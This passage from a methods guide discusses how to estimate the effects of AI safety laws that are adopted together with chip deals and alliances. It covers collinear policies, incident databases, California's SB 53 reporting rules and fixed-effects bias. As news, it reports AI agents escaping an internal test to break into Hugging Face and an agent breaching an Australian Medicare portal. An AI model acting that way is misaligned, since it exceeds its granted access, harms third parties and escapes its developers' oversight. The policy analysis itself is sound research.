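Some components vary in amount, as when a chip deal might allow 10,000 chips or 500,000. Researchers can use such differences to estimate bounds without assuming that no component does harm. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) propose a method based on how fast the outcome can change in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*.

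Suppose every country with a strict AI law may import at least 50,000 advanced chips, and those with exactly 50,000 have an average score of 60. An analyst wants to know what the average score would be under the same law if countries could import no chips. If a difference of 10,000 chips can change the score by at most 2 points, then a difference of 50,000 can change it by at most 10, so that average must lie between 50 and 70. The range widens as the unobserved combination gets further from the observed ones. The 2-point limit is still an assumption, but it is explicit, so critics can dispute it.

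Koo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of positivity problem. In a structural violation, the data could never contain a particular combination of conditions. In a practical one, the combination could occur but is so rare that a regression predicts its outcome mostly from the shape of the fitted model. A large trade dataset might well include one or two countries with a strict law and hardly any chips, and the regression would produce an estimate for that combination with no warning that it was mostly extrapolation.

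Koo and colleagues also tried their method on real data on pesticides and high blood pressure in mothers. Five of the seven classes of pesticide had a correlation above 0.8 with another class, which meant that few women had much exposure to one and little to the other. Standard methods suggested that some mixtures were protective, but this finding did not hold once the researchers allowed the outcome to vary modestly outside the well-observed region. In simulations, a standard estimator's confidence intervals contained the true value less often than their stated rate, while the new method's wider intervals contained it at least as often as stated.

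Controlling for national wealth, the size of the AI industry and the quality of the regulator makes confounding less likely, but each added characteristic makes it harder to find countries that match on all of them but have different AI policies.

### When components are correlated but not identical

If a few countries have only the law or only the terms, a regression can separate the two effects, provided they add up without an interaction. The remaining question is how precise the estimate will be.

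Let R² be the share of the variation in the law variable that the other policy variables explain. The remaining share, 1 − R², is all the regression can use to estimate the law's own effect. Compared with a case in which the policies are unrelated, the variance of the estimate grows by the *variance inflation factor*:

1 / (1 − R²)

An R² of 0.90 multiplies the variance of the estimate by 10, and an R² of 0.98 multiplies it by 50. The width of a confidence interval grows with the square root of the variance, so an estimate that would otherwise be accurate to within 3 points is accurate to within about 9 at an R² of 0.90 and about 21 at 0.98. An analyst would need ten or fifty times as much data of the same kind to restore the lost precision, and the number of countries limits how much data there can be.

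If half of 200 countries had the law and half had the terms, an R² of 0.90 would mean that about five countries had one without the other. At 0.98, only about one would. The estimate of the law's effect would then depend almost entirely on that country and on whatever else was unusual about it.

Real policies can be nearly this closely correlated. *The U.S. COVID-19 County Policy Database* records the restrictions that American counties imposed in early 2021. The correlation between closing restaurants and closing cinemas was 0.90, which implies an R² of 0.81 and a variance inflation factor of about 5 from that pair alone. Closing childcare had no correlation above 0.30 with any other restriction, so a researcher could have learned more about childcare closures than about restaurant closures from the same counties and months.

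Matthay, Hagan and colleagues (2021) made the broadest measurement of the problem in *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate*. They screened 6,794 articles that ten leading journals published in 2019 and found 55 studies of how social policies affect health. For those policies they could obtain 13 databases that record which countries, states, counties or cities had which policies and when. The databases cover 502 policies on subjects including tobacco, guns, cannabis, pensions and family leave.

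Matthay and colleagues predicted each policy in a database from all the others. For 65 percent of policies, the others explained more than 90 percent of the variation across places and times. The regression software sometimes dropped policies because they tracked others so closely.

They then measured the loss of precision by simulation. They invented an outcome that the policy of interest didn't affect, and regressed it on that policy, all the others, and a separate intercept for every place and period. Next they randomly shuffled each policy across places and periods, so that the policies no longer coincided, and ran the same regression. After a thousand rounds for each policy, the variance of the estimated effect was a median of 57 times as large with the real pattern of adoption as with the shuffled one. By the formula above, that would imply an R² of about 0.98.

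The figure of 57 may somewhat overstate the effect of co-occurrence alone. Laws usually stay in force for years, so the intercepts for place and period already explain much of when and where a law applies. Shuffling removes both that pattern and the overlap between policies, so the ratio includes the effects of both. Matthay and colleagues also assumed that every policy in a database affects the outcome. A researcher who could rule some of them out would need fewer controls and lose less precision.

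However, they looked for overlap only within each subject area. They checked whether tobacco laws coincided with other tobacco laws, but not with tax reform. An AI package crosses subject areas by definition, so a database of AI laws would miss the trade and alliance terms.

The results varied widely. State cannabis rules were the most tightly bundled, and four of them coincided perfectly. National policies on the rights of sexual minorities were nearly independent of one another. For child tax rebates, the variance rose by only 7 percent, while estimates for many family-leave policies were too imprecise to be useful. Policies tended to overlap less at the national level than at the state level, which is mildly encouraging for research on AI laws. But they overlapped more where they were rare or depended on a single parent law, and both are currently true of AI regulation.

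### Seven remedies

*What to Do When Everything Happens at Once* (Matthay, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2021) sets out seven ways to deal with measures that start at the same time. Most of them change the question, so it matters which question an analyst answers.

Adjustment estimates the law's own effect across the whole sample by including the other policies in the regression. For AI laws, that would mean separate variables for trade terms, chip access and alliance membership. Only three of the sixteen possible policy combinations are available, so the analyst would have to estimate the other thirteen by assuming that the policies' effects simply add up. One policy's coefficient can also include part of another's effect, even in larger panels. RAND's *Concurrent Policies Simulation Tool* lets researchers check in advance how well common models perform when they include or omit a second policy.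 Its simulations use American opioid deaths, so an AI researcher would have to build an equivalent with far fewer jurisdictions.

A second remedy is to restrict the sample to places where the other policies don't vary. Health researchers have done this by comparing families who receive two American food programmes with families who receive only one of them. Both groups receive that one, so it can't explain the difference between them. For AI, the natural equivalent is to compare American states, which all have the same trade agreements, export controls and allies. This would answer the narrower question of what a state law does in the country that controls the chips. However, few frontier developers are based outside California, and any that follow its law everywhere would make the law's effect harder to detect.

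The third remedy is to choose an outcome that the law should affect and the other measures should not. The American Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers, often changes at the same time as other welfare policies, but most of the money arrives between February and April. Rehkopf and colleagues, whose work Matthay and colleagues describe, therefore looked for changes in health in those months among people eligible for the credit. If Norland's law required developers to report serious incidents within fifteen days, an analyst could examine the share of reports that arrive on time, which a chip deal would hardly affect. The analyst could also check disclosures on subjects that the law does not cover. If those improved equally, the law probably didn't cause the improvement in incident reporting. This remedy is limited because prompt reports are only a small part of safety.

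Measuring a law's details, and not only whether it exists, can also help. Two countries may both have an AI law and a chip deal but differ in the size of their fines or the number of their inspectors. If those details are less closely tied to the chip deal than the law's existence is, they leave more variation to study. South Korea may offer such a case over time, because its delayed fines could begin while the trade and security terms stay the same. Comparing developers before and after the fines begin would estimate the effect of adding fines to an existing law, but not the effect of having a law at all. Firms that prepare early would make the effect of the fines look smaller.

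The fifth remedy uses Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a *prior*, a statement of how large the analyst expected each effect to be before seeing the data. Priors can stabilize an estimate when policies overlap heavily but not completely. If they overlap completely, the prior alone determines how the total effect is divided among them. Suppose again that the package effect is 20 points, with no interaction. One analyst expects 15 points from the law and 5 from the terms, and another expects the reverse. Both predicted a total of 20, so the result fits both predictions, and each analyst keeps the original split no matter how many countries are in the study. In a case like this, readers should ask for the estimate under several priors.

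The last two remedies do not separate the policies. An analyst can compare countries that have the whole package with countries that have none of it. Or the analyst can combine the policies into an index, such as a count of how many a country has, and estimate how the outcome changes as the index rises. A simple count treats the policies as interchangeable. That might be tolerable for testing, reporting and audit duties, which have a common purpose. It would be hard to defend for an index that gave equal points to a duty to test models and a promise to block chip resales, because the two should affect different outcomes. Experts could assign weights to the policies, but this would help only if they already knew the effects that the study was meant to find.

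Health researchers have used these remedies more often than they have checked for co-occurring policies. *What to Do When Everything Happens at Once* found that only 17 of the 55 studies reported checking for any, while about two thirds used at least one approach that happens to help. The most common approaches were adjustment, specific outcomes and finer measures of the policy.

A better option for governments is to introduce a policy at randomly staggered times where possible, as Evidence for Action's *Evaluating the health effects of co-occurring social policies* recommends. A national AI regulator could draw lots to decide which developers to inspect first. The same chip deal and alliances would apply to all of them, so a difference between developers inspected early and those still waiting would show the effect of inspections under those terms. The comparison would miss any improvement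 that every developer made in anticipation of inspections, and with only a handful of developers, it could detect only a large difference.

### Is the package effect the right target?

Researchers disagree about whether studying the package is a sensible response to how governments behave or a way to avoid the hard question.

Matthay and colleagues argue that if governments always adopt certain policies together, the combined effect may be the one most relevant to decisions. An estimate of the law alone would describe a choice between that law and nothing, which no government faces. Estimating the package effect also requires fewer assumptions, because the data include outcomes both with and without the package. Zubizarreta, Beccia and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiologic approaches to policy research*, add that studying policies in groups may better reflect how people experience the law.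 In their account, studies of single policies still suit researchers who want to identify a specific measure that a government could change.

One worry about this approach is that it chooses the target to fit the available data. Koo and colleagues say that a related practice, redefining an intervention so that it produces only treatments already found in the data, "moves the goalposts". They accept that the new target can be useful if it is meaningful in itself. But it doesn't answer the original question, so they prefer to report a range for the original target.

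Another objection is that packages differ, so their average effect may describe none of them, as Rubinstein and colleagues showed for policies recorded only as yes or no. *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026) similarly argues that an average over all the jurisdictions that adopt a policy at the same time may be "well identified" and still fail to answer the policy question.

*Which Policy Works, and Where?* addresses this problem by grouping jurisdictions by type of policy, even if they adopted it in different years, and comparing each group with jurisdictions that have not yet adopted anything. This works best when each type has several adopters. The jackknife, one of the paper's main tools for measuring uncertainty, repeats the estimate with one jurisdiction left out each time. It fails when a type has only one adopter, because leaving out that jurisdiction leaves nothing to estimate.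 Sorting AI packages into types narrow enough to make them comparable would leave most packages as the only one of their type.

The practical case for estimating the package's combined effect is weaker for AI than for policies that are always adopted together. California and Britain show that governments can adopt one component without the other, so the component effects matter even where nobody can estimate them well. A minister who cites the package effect as proof that the law worked is evading the question of what the law itself did.

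An honest report on the lottery would give the effect of the package, the possible range for the law alone, and the assumptions behind each. The package raised the score by 20 points. The law alone would have changed it by between 0 and 20 points if neither the law nor the added terms could have lowered the score, and by between −40 and 60 points if either might have.

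## Measuring AI safety, and who counts as regulated

A real study has to construct the safety score that was given in the imaginary lottery. It must rely on records that companies, journalists or officials keep, and a law can change what they record as well as how safe AI is. The study must also decide who counts as regulated, which is difficult because a few developers build nearly all frontier models and often sell the same model worldwide.

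### Incident databases

Editors select and describe the cases of harm in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar repository. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds such cases automatically in the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three and counted 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. About two thirds appeared only in the OECD monitor. The companies that provided or used the AI systems reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

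*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition of an incident. If each filter independently let through 80 percent of cases, only 26 percent would reach the database. Dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer has a good chance of getting through. Slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce a reportable event, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children.

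Such gaps would do less damage to a before-and-after comparison if they stayed constant, but both the OECD's method and journalists' interests have changed. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the OECD switched from traditional machine learning to large language models in November 2024. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began nine months later, so a baseline longer than that would mix two methods unless the OECD finishes reclassifying its older entries. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some have lost coverage relative to others.

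Incident counts should also be adjusted for how much people use AI. If a chip deal doubled the number of people using AI in Norland, incidents could double without any system becoming more dangerous. A January 2026 talk on the OECD's data, hosted on Underline, reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all AI news events was stable. However, news coverage is a poor substitute for a measure of use.

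### Why a reporting duty can raise the count

California's frontier AI act, SB 53, has required incident reports since January 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). They file the reports through a confidential portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the state's emergency services office (Cal OES). Researchers will see only anonymised annual summaries, which begin in 2027.

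The definition is narrow. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but a California State Assembly analysis of the bill put the threshold for such risks at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), the EU law did require a report, and OpenAI disclosed the events to European regulators. A dataset of mandatory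 reports would therefore include the incident for Europe but not for California, where OpenAI is based.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's legislators wanted SB 53 to produce evidence for later policy. The paper argues that the state still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. More reporting would help regulators, but it would make a simple count of incidents misleading.

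Suppose 100 serious incidents occur in Norland in the year before its law. Developers notice half of them and report a fifth of those they notice, so the official record contains 10. The law then makes developers more careful, and the true number falls to 80. They still notice half but now report half of those, so the record contains 20. If nothing changed in Eastmark, difference-in-differences would show an increase of 10 incidents, although the true number fell by 20.

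With 80 true incidents, the recorded number would have fallen only if developers had reported fewer than 25 percent of the incidents they noticed. A modest improvement in reporting can therefore hide a large improvement in safety.

The share of incidents that goes unreported is rarely known, but a lawsuit gives a rough indication. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80 (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). If those figures are right, the public knew of about a third at most, and full publication would have roughly tripled OpenAI's count even if its agents had behaved no differently. No court has tested the allegations, and the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles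 it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

### The Medicare portal and the reporting lag

Incidents can also take months to enter the record. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

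Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. Staff there first saw the message the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about the breach on 19 September. Four days later Albanese publicly complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify Australia, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

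The AI Incident Database dates the breach of a government system to 18 June. An analyst who downloaded the database in August would have found nothing for that date, while one who downloaded it in October could have found the breach. Because incidents are added late, the most recent months in any such dataset look safer than they were. These are usually the months after a new law, so the lag makes the law look more effective. Better reporting makes it look less effective, and the two errors may not cancel out.

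One remedy is to count only incidents that became public within a fixed time after the harm began, such as 90 days. A 90-day limit would make the periods before and after the law comparable, but it would exclude the Medicare breach, which became public about a week too late. This approach also requires knowing when the harm began. For 865 of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings, they had to use the date under which a database listed the incident.

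A legal deadline would have removed only part of the lag. OpenAI's email went out 83 days after the breach, and up to 54 of those days passed before the company recorded the incident. A rule like California's, which allows 15 days to report after discovery, would have required notice by about 27 August, two weeks before the email. But California's rule probably would not have applied, since there is no sign that the breach injured anyone.

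A developer also can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI became aware of the July break-in only after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it three days after the last recorded activity.

The Medicare breach may also affect which countries have laws to study. Information Age reports that it strengthened the Australian government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. If incidents then fall from an unusually high level, some of the decline might have happened without the law.

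### Documents, scores, tests and releases

Developers write their own safety frameworks and system cards, the latter being reports on capabilities and risks published with new models. SB 53 requires large developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but according to the Assembly's analysis, the bill set no particular standard for the explanation. Counting published frameworks would therefore measure little besides compliance.

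Broken promises are better evidence of a developer's conduct. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An analyst could count such lapses, but the count would be zero for a company that promised nothing.

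Disclosures can also become less informative once officials ask for them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that cybersecurity warnings in American companies' financial filings used to be associated with later breaches. The association weakened after regulators issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to warn of cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed.

Outside researchers also score developers on transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, which added new questions and companies in 2025.

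The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine AI companies twice a year on their safety practices. For the summer 2026 index, seven reviewers graded 37 indicators, mostly from public documents, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). No company earned better than a C+. The grades do not certify how safely individual models perform in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. The institute publishes the grades partly to put pressure on companies, so the index might itself improve the practices it measures, in countries with and without an AI law.

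Independent tests come closer to measuring the models themselves. More countries now have government institutes for AI safety or security, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but these are of limited use for estimating a law's effect unless they run the same tests on models from before and after the law. Developers' own results are a weak substitute. Wan and colleagues found that companies often disclose evaluations, but with little outside involvement and little information on whether the test material was in the model's training data.

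A delayed or withheld release might show that a safety rule constrained a developer, but it might also reflect a software fault or a shortage of chips. Outsiders learn of it mainly when the company or the press reveals it. Unreleased models can also do harm. OpenAI says the July break-in mainly involved an internal research model.

| Outcome | Who produces it | Coverage | Start | What it misses |
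|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Editors; the OECD's automated news search | Publicly reported harm, mostly in English for the AI Incident Database | Merged data from 2016; current OECD method from Nov 2024 | Unreported and slow harms |
| California's incident reports | Developers and members of the public | Critical safety incidents | Jan 2026; public summaries from 2027 | Most incidents without death or injury |
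| EU incident reports | Developers | Serious incidents, including some in internal tests | Aug 2025 for the most capable general-purpose models | Incidents developers don't notice; details mostly closed to the public |
| Safety frameworks and system cards | Developers | Twelve developers with frameworks after the Seoul summit | Frameworks mostly from 2024 | Whether developers do what they promise |
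| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Academic researchers | Major developers, yearly | 2023 | Safety work that companies don't disclose |
| AI Safety Index | Outside reviewers | Nine companies, twice a year | 2024 | How models perform in use |
| Independent evaluations | Government institutes and private testers | Models the testers can access | Varies by tester | Untested models and real conditions of use |
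| Delayed or withheld releases | Developers and journalists | Publicly known cases | No regular series | Secret delays and harm from internal use |

### Country, developer, model or deployment

Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, five belong to American groups, three are Chinese and one, Mistral, is French. A study with one observation per home country would therefore have three observations.

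The country is still the natural unit for trade and alliance terms, because governments sign them. It suits safety laws less well, since the EU AI Act covers American developers that sell in Europe. Harm may also occur outside both the developer's country and the places whose safety laws cover it. A dataset organised by where harm occurs would list the Medicare breach under Australia, which had no AI safety law, while one organised by developer would list it under the United States.

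One reason to use developers as the unit of analysis is that they make the decisions about testing, but few large developers are entirely unregulated. Most sell in several markets, so each is subject to several laws to different degrees. An analyst could measure a developer's exposure by the share of its revenue that comes from countries with an AI safety law, if the company published that figure.

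Researchers can compare models within one company. SB 53 requires incident reports for frontier models but only encourages them for less capable ones, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. A developer has the same access to chips and the same allied governments for both kinds of model, so comparing them would remove some of the confounding from trade and alliance terms. However, extra chips may go mainly to the frontier models, and a developer that improves its tests for those models may also use the tests on its less capable ones.

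A deployment is the version of a model that customers in one place can use. Norland's version of a chatbot might have stricter age checks than Eastmark's because Norland's law requires them, and comparing the two versions would show the effect of that requirement. The comparison would miss any improvement the law caused in the underlying model, because both countries would receive it.

### When the control country changes too

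A *spillover* is an effect of one jurisdiction's law on units outside that jurisdiction. In the original example, Norland's disclosure score rose by 22 points and Eastmark's by 8, so the difference-in-differences estimate was 14. Suppose 5 of Eastmark's 8 points came from Norland's law, because Eastmark's developers sell in Norland and publish the same documents everywhere. Without the law, disclosure would have risen by 3 points in both countries. The package therefore added 22 − 3 = 19 points in Norland, 5 more than the estimate.

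In general,

estimate = effect in the regulated country − spillover to the control country.

If every developer applied Norland's rules worldwide, the two terms would be equal and the estimate would be zero, even though the law had raised disclosure everywhere. If developers instead moved risky experiments to Eastmark to avoid the law, this spillover would make Eastmark less safe, and the estimate would exceed the law's benefit to Norland.

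The usual argument for expecting worldwide compliance is what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels Effect". Companies follow EU rules even where they don't have to, because separate versions are costly and the European market is too valuable to lose. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) criticises the inference from this compliance to the claim that European rules deserve to apply worldwide. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) reports that the AI Act is expected to become a global standard in practice, but notes doubts about its enforcement. Neither paper measures how many AI developers have changed their products outside Europe.

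There is some indirect evidence. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident shows that the EU's law can reach an internal test by an American company. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models were more transparent than average. That fits the theory, but companies that were already transparent may have been more willing to sign.

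Other facts suggest the opposite. The average transparency score fell in the year the EU's duties began, although changes to the index make that weak evidence. Mistral, the only EU-based company in the AI Safety Index, received an F, though its failure to answer the survey may have lowered its grade. Reporting to European regulators didn't require OpenAI to file the same report in California. Companies can easily meet reporting duties separately in each jurisdiction. A rule about how to train a model is more likely to have effects everywhere, because training a second model for one market would be expensive.

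Both laws and company practices spread. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. States that copy a law can't serve as untreated comparisons for long. An analyst could instead use developers that sell nothing in the regulated market as the comparison group, but they would probably differ from global developers in many other ways.

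### Thousands of results from ten developers

Model-level data can make a study look much larger than it is. Suppose five regulated and five unregulated developers each contribute 300 test results, for a total of 3,000. Results from the same developer resemble one another because the company uses the same staff, training methods and safety policies throughout. If developers contribute equal numbers of results, a standard formula converts the total into an effective number of independent observations:

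effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here N is the total number of results, m is the number per developer and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same developer. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 results carry as much information as 3,000 / 150.5, or about 20, independent ones. Collecting ten times as many from the same developers would leave this effective number at about 20. Adding developers would raise it, but there are few to add.

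Analysts usually allow for this by *clustering*, which means calculating uncertainty as if groups of results, rather than single results, were independent. The groups should match the level at which the policy varies. If all five regulated developers are in Norland and the five unregulated ones are in Eastmark, there are only two groups. Analysts then can't tell whether a difference between them came from the package or from something else that happened in one country.

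Incident counts have the same weakness. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla and Facebook each accounted for about 6 percent of the cases it examined in the AI Incident Database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns that one product can generate many incidents and that databases may record related events separately. California's complaint against OpenAI includes 80 or more incidents from that one company, and a single improvement to the company's test environment might have prevented many of them.

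### Outcomes that only the law is likely to move

One of Matthay and colleagues' remedies is to study an outcome that only the law affects, and the best candidates are administrative. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries, every three months by default, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A chip deal gives developers no reason to file these summaries, and an alliance gives them little. Because the summaries are confidential, a researcher would need the state's help to find out who filed them and when.

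Many more outcomes could respond to both the law and the trade and alliance terms. In the Medicare case, Australia's signals intelligence agency contacted OpenAI and helped arrange a call with its security team. A closer alliance might speed up such contacts even without a new law. A law could also delay a model's release by requiring more tests, while extra chips let the developer finish them sooner. These effects might cancel out and leave the release date unchanged.

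Diplomacy could also increase the amount of published safety information. The Hiroshima AI Process, which began among the G7 countries, has had a voluntary reporting framework since February 2025, and the OECD has analysed submissions from 20 organisations. Disclosure may also grow without a safety law or an international agreement. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025, according to a figure cited by Allmendinger and colleagues. The American securities regulator had declined to adopt disclosure rules specific to AI.

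Policymakers care most about serious harm, which every part of a package could affect. A study could therefore measure timely filing and also count the incidents that victims detected themselves, as Hugging Face did. Timely filing would show whether developers obeyed the law. The count of incidents detected by victims depends less on developers' willingness to report, so it would better show whether harm fell after the package, though not which part reduced it.

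## Panel regressions with several policies at once

Researchers who have safety scores for many countries over several years usually analyse them with a *two-way fixed effects regression*. It gives every country and every year its own intercept. A country's intercept absorbs whatever is permanently different about that country, and a year's intercept absorbs whatever happened everywhere in that year. With one variable for the AI law and one for the trade and alliance terms, the regression is

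score(i,t) = α(i) + γ(t) + β × law(i,t) + δ × terms(i,t) + error(i,t)

Here, i is the country and t is the year. The variable law(i,t) is 1 if country i has an AI law in year t and 0 if it doesn't, and terms(i,t) is defined the same way for the terms. With two countries, two years and no variable for the terms, β is the difference-in-differences estimate from the Norland example.

*Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille 2020) shows that β can be a badly wrong estimate of the law's effect with the terms held constant if a policy has a larger effect in some countries than in others. Many researchers would still read β that way. Almost 20 percent of the empirical papers that the *American Economic Review* published from 2010 to 2012 used two-way fixed effects regressions, and 18 percent of those included several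 treatments.

### What the law's coefficient contains

Suppose the scores of countries A and B would each have risen 3 points this year without any new policy. A adopts both the law and the terms, and B adopts only the terms. The law adds 2 points in A. The terms add 5 points in A, where developers were short of chips, but only 1 point in B, where they already had plenty. A's score rises by 3 + 2 + 5 = 10, and B's by 3 + 1 = 4.

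Subtracting B's rise from A's gives 10 − 4 = 6 points, three times the law's true effect. Both countries adopted the terms, but the subtraction doesn't cancel their effect because they added 4 points more in A than in B. If the terms had added 5 points in both countries, B would have gained 8 and the comparison would have given the law's true effect, 10 − 8 = 2.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille call this error contamination. Their Theorem 1 describes it for a panel of any size. If all countries would have followed parallel trends without either policy, then on average

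β = Σ w(i,t) × L(i,t) + Σ w(i,t) × T(i,t)

The first sum runs over every country and year with the law, and the second over every country and year with the terms. L(i,t) is the law's effect in country i and year t, with the terms left as they actually were. T(i,t) is the effect of the terms alone. The weights w(i,t) add up to 1 in the first sum and 0 in the second, and some weights in each sum can be negative.

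The weights come from a preliminary regression that predicts the law variable from the intercepts and the terms variable. The leftover for each country and year is the part of the law variable that this regression fails to predict. If all countries count equally, the weight for a country and year is its leftover divided by the sum of the leftovers across all countries and years with the law in force. Least squares makes the leftovers sum to zero across the countries and years with the terms in force, so the effects of the terms cancel if they are equal everywhere. If the effects differ, part of them usually remains in β.

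Negative weights on the law's own effects are a separate problem because they can make the law look harmful even when it helps in every country. If the law adds 1 point in one country and 4 in another, and their weights are 1.5 and −0.5, the first part of β is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.5.

Adding a variable for having both components can correct β but give a misleading estimate of the interaction. Suppose that in the same year country C adopts only the law, which adds 2 points there too, and country D adopts nothing. Without the extra variable, β averages the comparisons of C with D and A with B, so it is (2 + 6) / 2 = 4. With it, β depends only on C and D and is correctly 2. But the new variable's coefficient, which a trade negotiator would take for the interaction, is 6 − 2 = 4. The true interaction is zero, because the law adds 2 points with or without the terms. In longer panels, the extra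 variable can also make the contamination of β worse.

With more than two components, the weights on the other policies need not sum to zero. The law's coefficient can be wrong even if every policy has the same effect in every country. This can happen if an analyst enters the chip deal and the alliance as separate variables and the deal works better inside the alliance.

The same problem affects regressions that estimate a single policy's effect separately for two groups, such as rich and poor countries. The estimate for rich countries can include part of the policy's effect in poor ones. This case is easy to fix by giving each group its own year intercepts, which makes the regression equivalent to two separate ones.

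### When a control makes the estimate worse

The timetable below extends the example to six countries and four years.

| Country | AI law in force | Trade and alliance terms in force |
|---|---|---|
| A | Years 2 to 4 | Years 2 to 4 |
| B | Never | Years 2 to 4 |
| C | Years 3 and 4 | Never |
| D | Never | Never |
| E | Year 4 | Years 1 to 4 |
| F | Years 1 to 4 | Never |

Suppose the law adds 2 points wherever it is in force, and every effect is immediate and constant. The next table shows the law's coefficient under three assumptions about the terms. The terms' effect in E doesn't change the coefficient, because E has the terms throughout and its intercept absorbs their effect.

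| Points the terms add in A | Points the terms add in B | Law's coefficient, terms included in the regression | Law's coefficient, terms left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.94 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.06 | 1.55 |

The true answer is 2 in every row. Controlling for the terms reduces the error in the top two rows but roughly doubles it in the bottom row, from 0.45 to 0.94 points.

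Omitting the terms raises the estimate because the regression attributes part of their effect in A to the law. In the bottom row, the terms also had a larger effect in B than in A, which lowers the estimate. These two errors partly offset each other when the regression doesn't control for the terms. Controlling for them removes only the upward error.

Controlling for anything that affects the outcome and is correlated with the policy of interest, as textbooks advise, works if effects are the same everywhere. If they aren't, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that leaving out a policy can cause bias even if its adoption is uncorrelated with the law's, and that including it can cause even more bias. The risk grows as the law and the trade and alliance terms overlap more, because controlling for the terms then leaves little variation in the law, and dividing by a small total can produce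 very large positive and negative weights. The same overlap also inflates the variance of the estimate.

The sign and size of the bias depend on unobserved effects, so the two economists compare worst cases. They assume that no policy changes the outcome by more than some amount B in any country and year. The largest possible bias is then B multiplied by a number that depends only on the weights. That number grows as the weights on the law's own effects become less equal and as the weights on the other policies' effects get further from zero. A researcher can calculate the number for the regressions with and without the extra policy and compare the two without knowing B. The calculation requires no outcome data, because the weights depend only on which countries adopted which policies and when. A free program, twowayfeweights, computes the weights.

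Controlling for the second policy worked well in one of Griffin and colleagues' opioid regressions, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. RAND describes simulations that varied the size of the two policies' effects and the time between their enactment, and such a control works well if each policy has much the same effect everywhere.

### Daycare rules in American states

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille tested their argument on a 2011 study of daycare by Hotz and Xiao, which covered the fifty American states and the District of Columbia in 1987, 1992 and 1997. States set minimum years of schooling for directors of daycare centres and a minimum number of staff per child. Small daycares in people's homes were exempt from both rules, so they could gain customers if stricter rules made centres more expensive, or lose customers if the rules made centres better.

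In the original regression, which included both rules, each additional year of required schooling reduced the revenue of home daycares by an estimated amount of about $0.45 million. Without twelve background controls, the estimated reduction was $0.57 million, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $0.28 million to $0.85 million.

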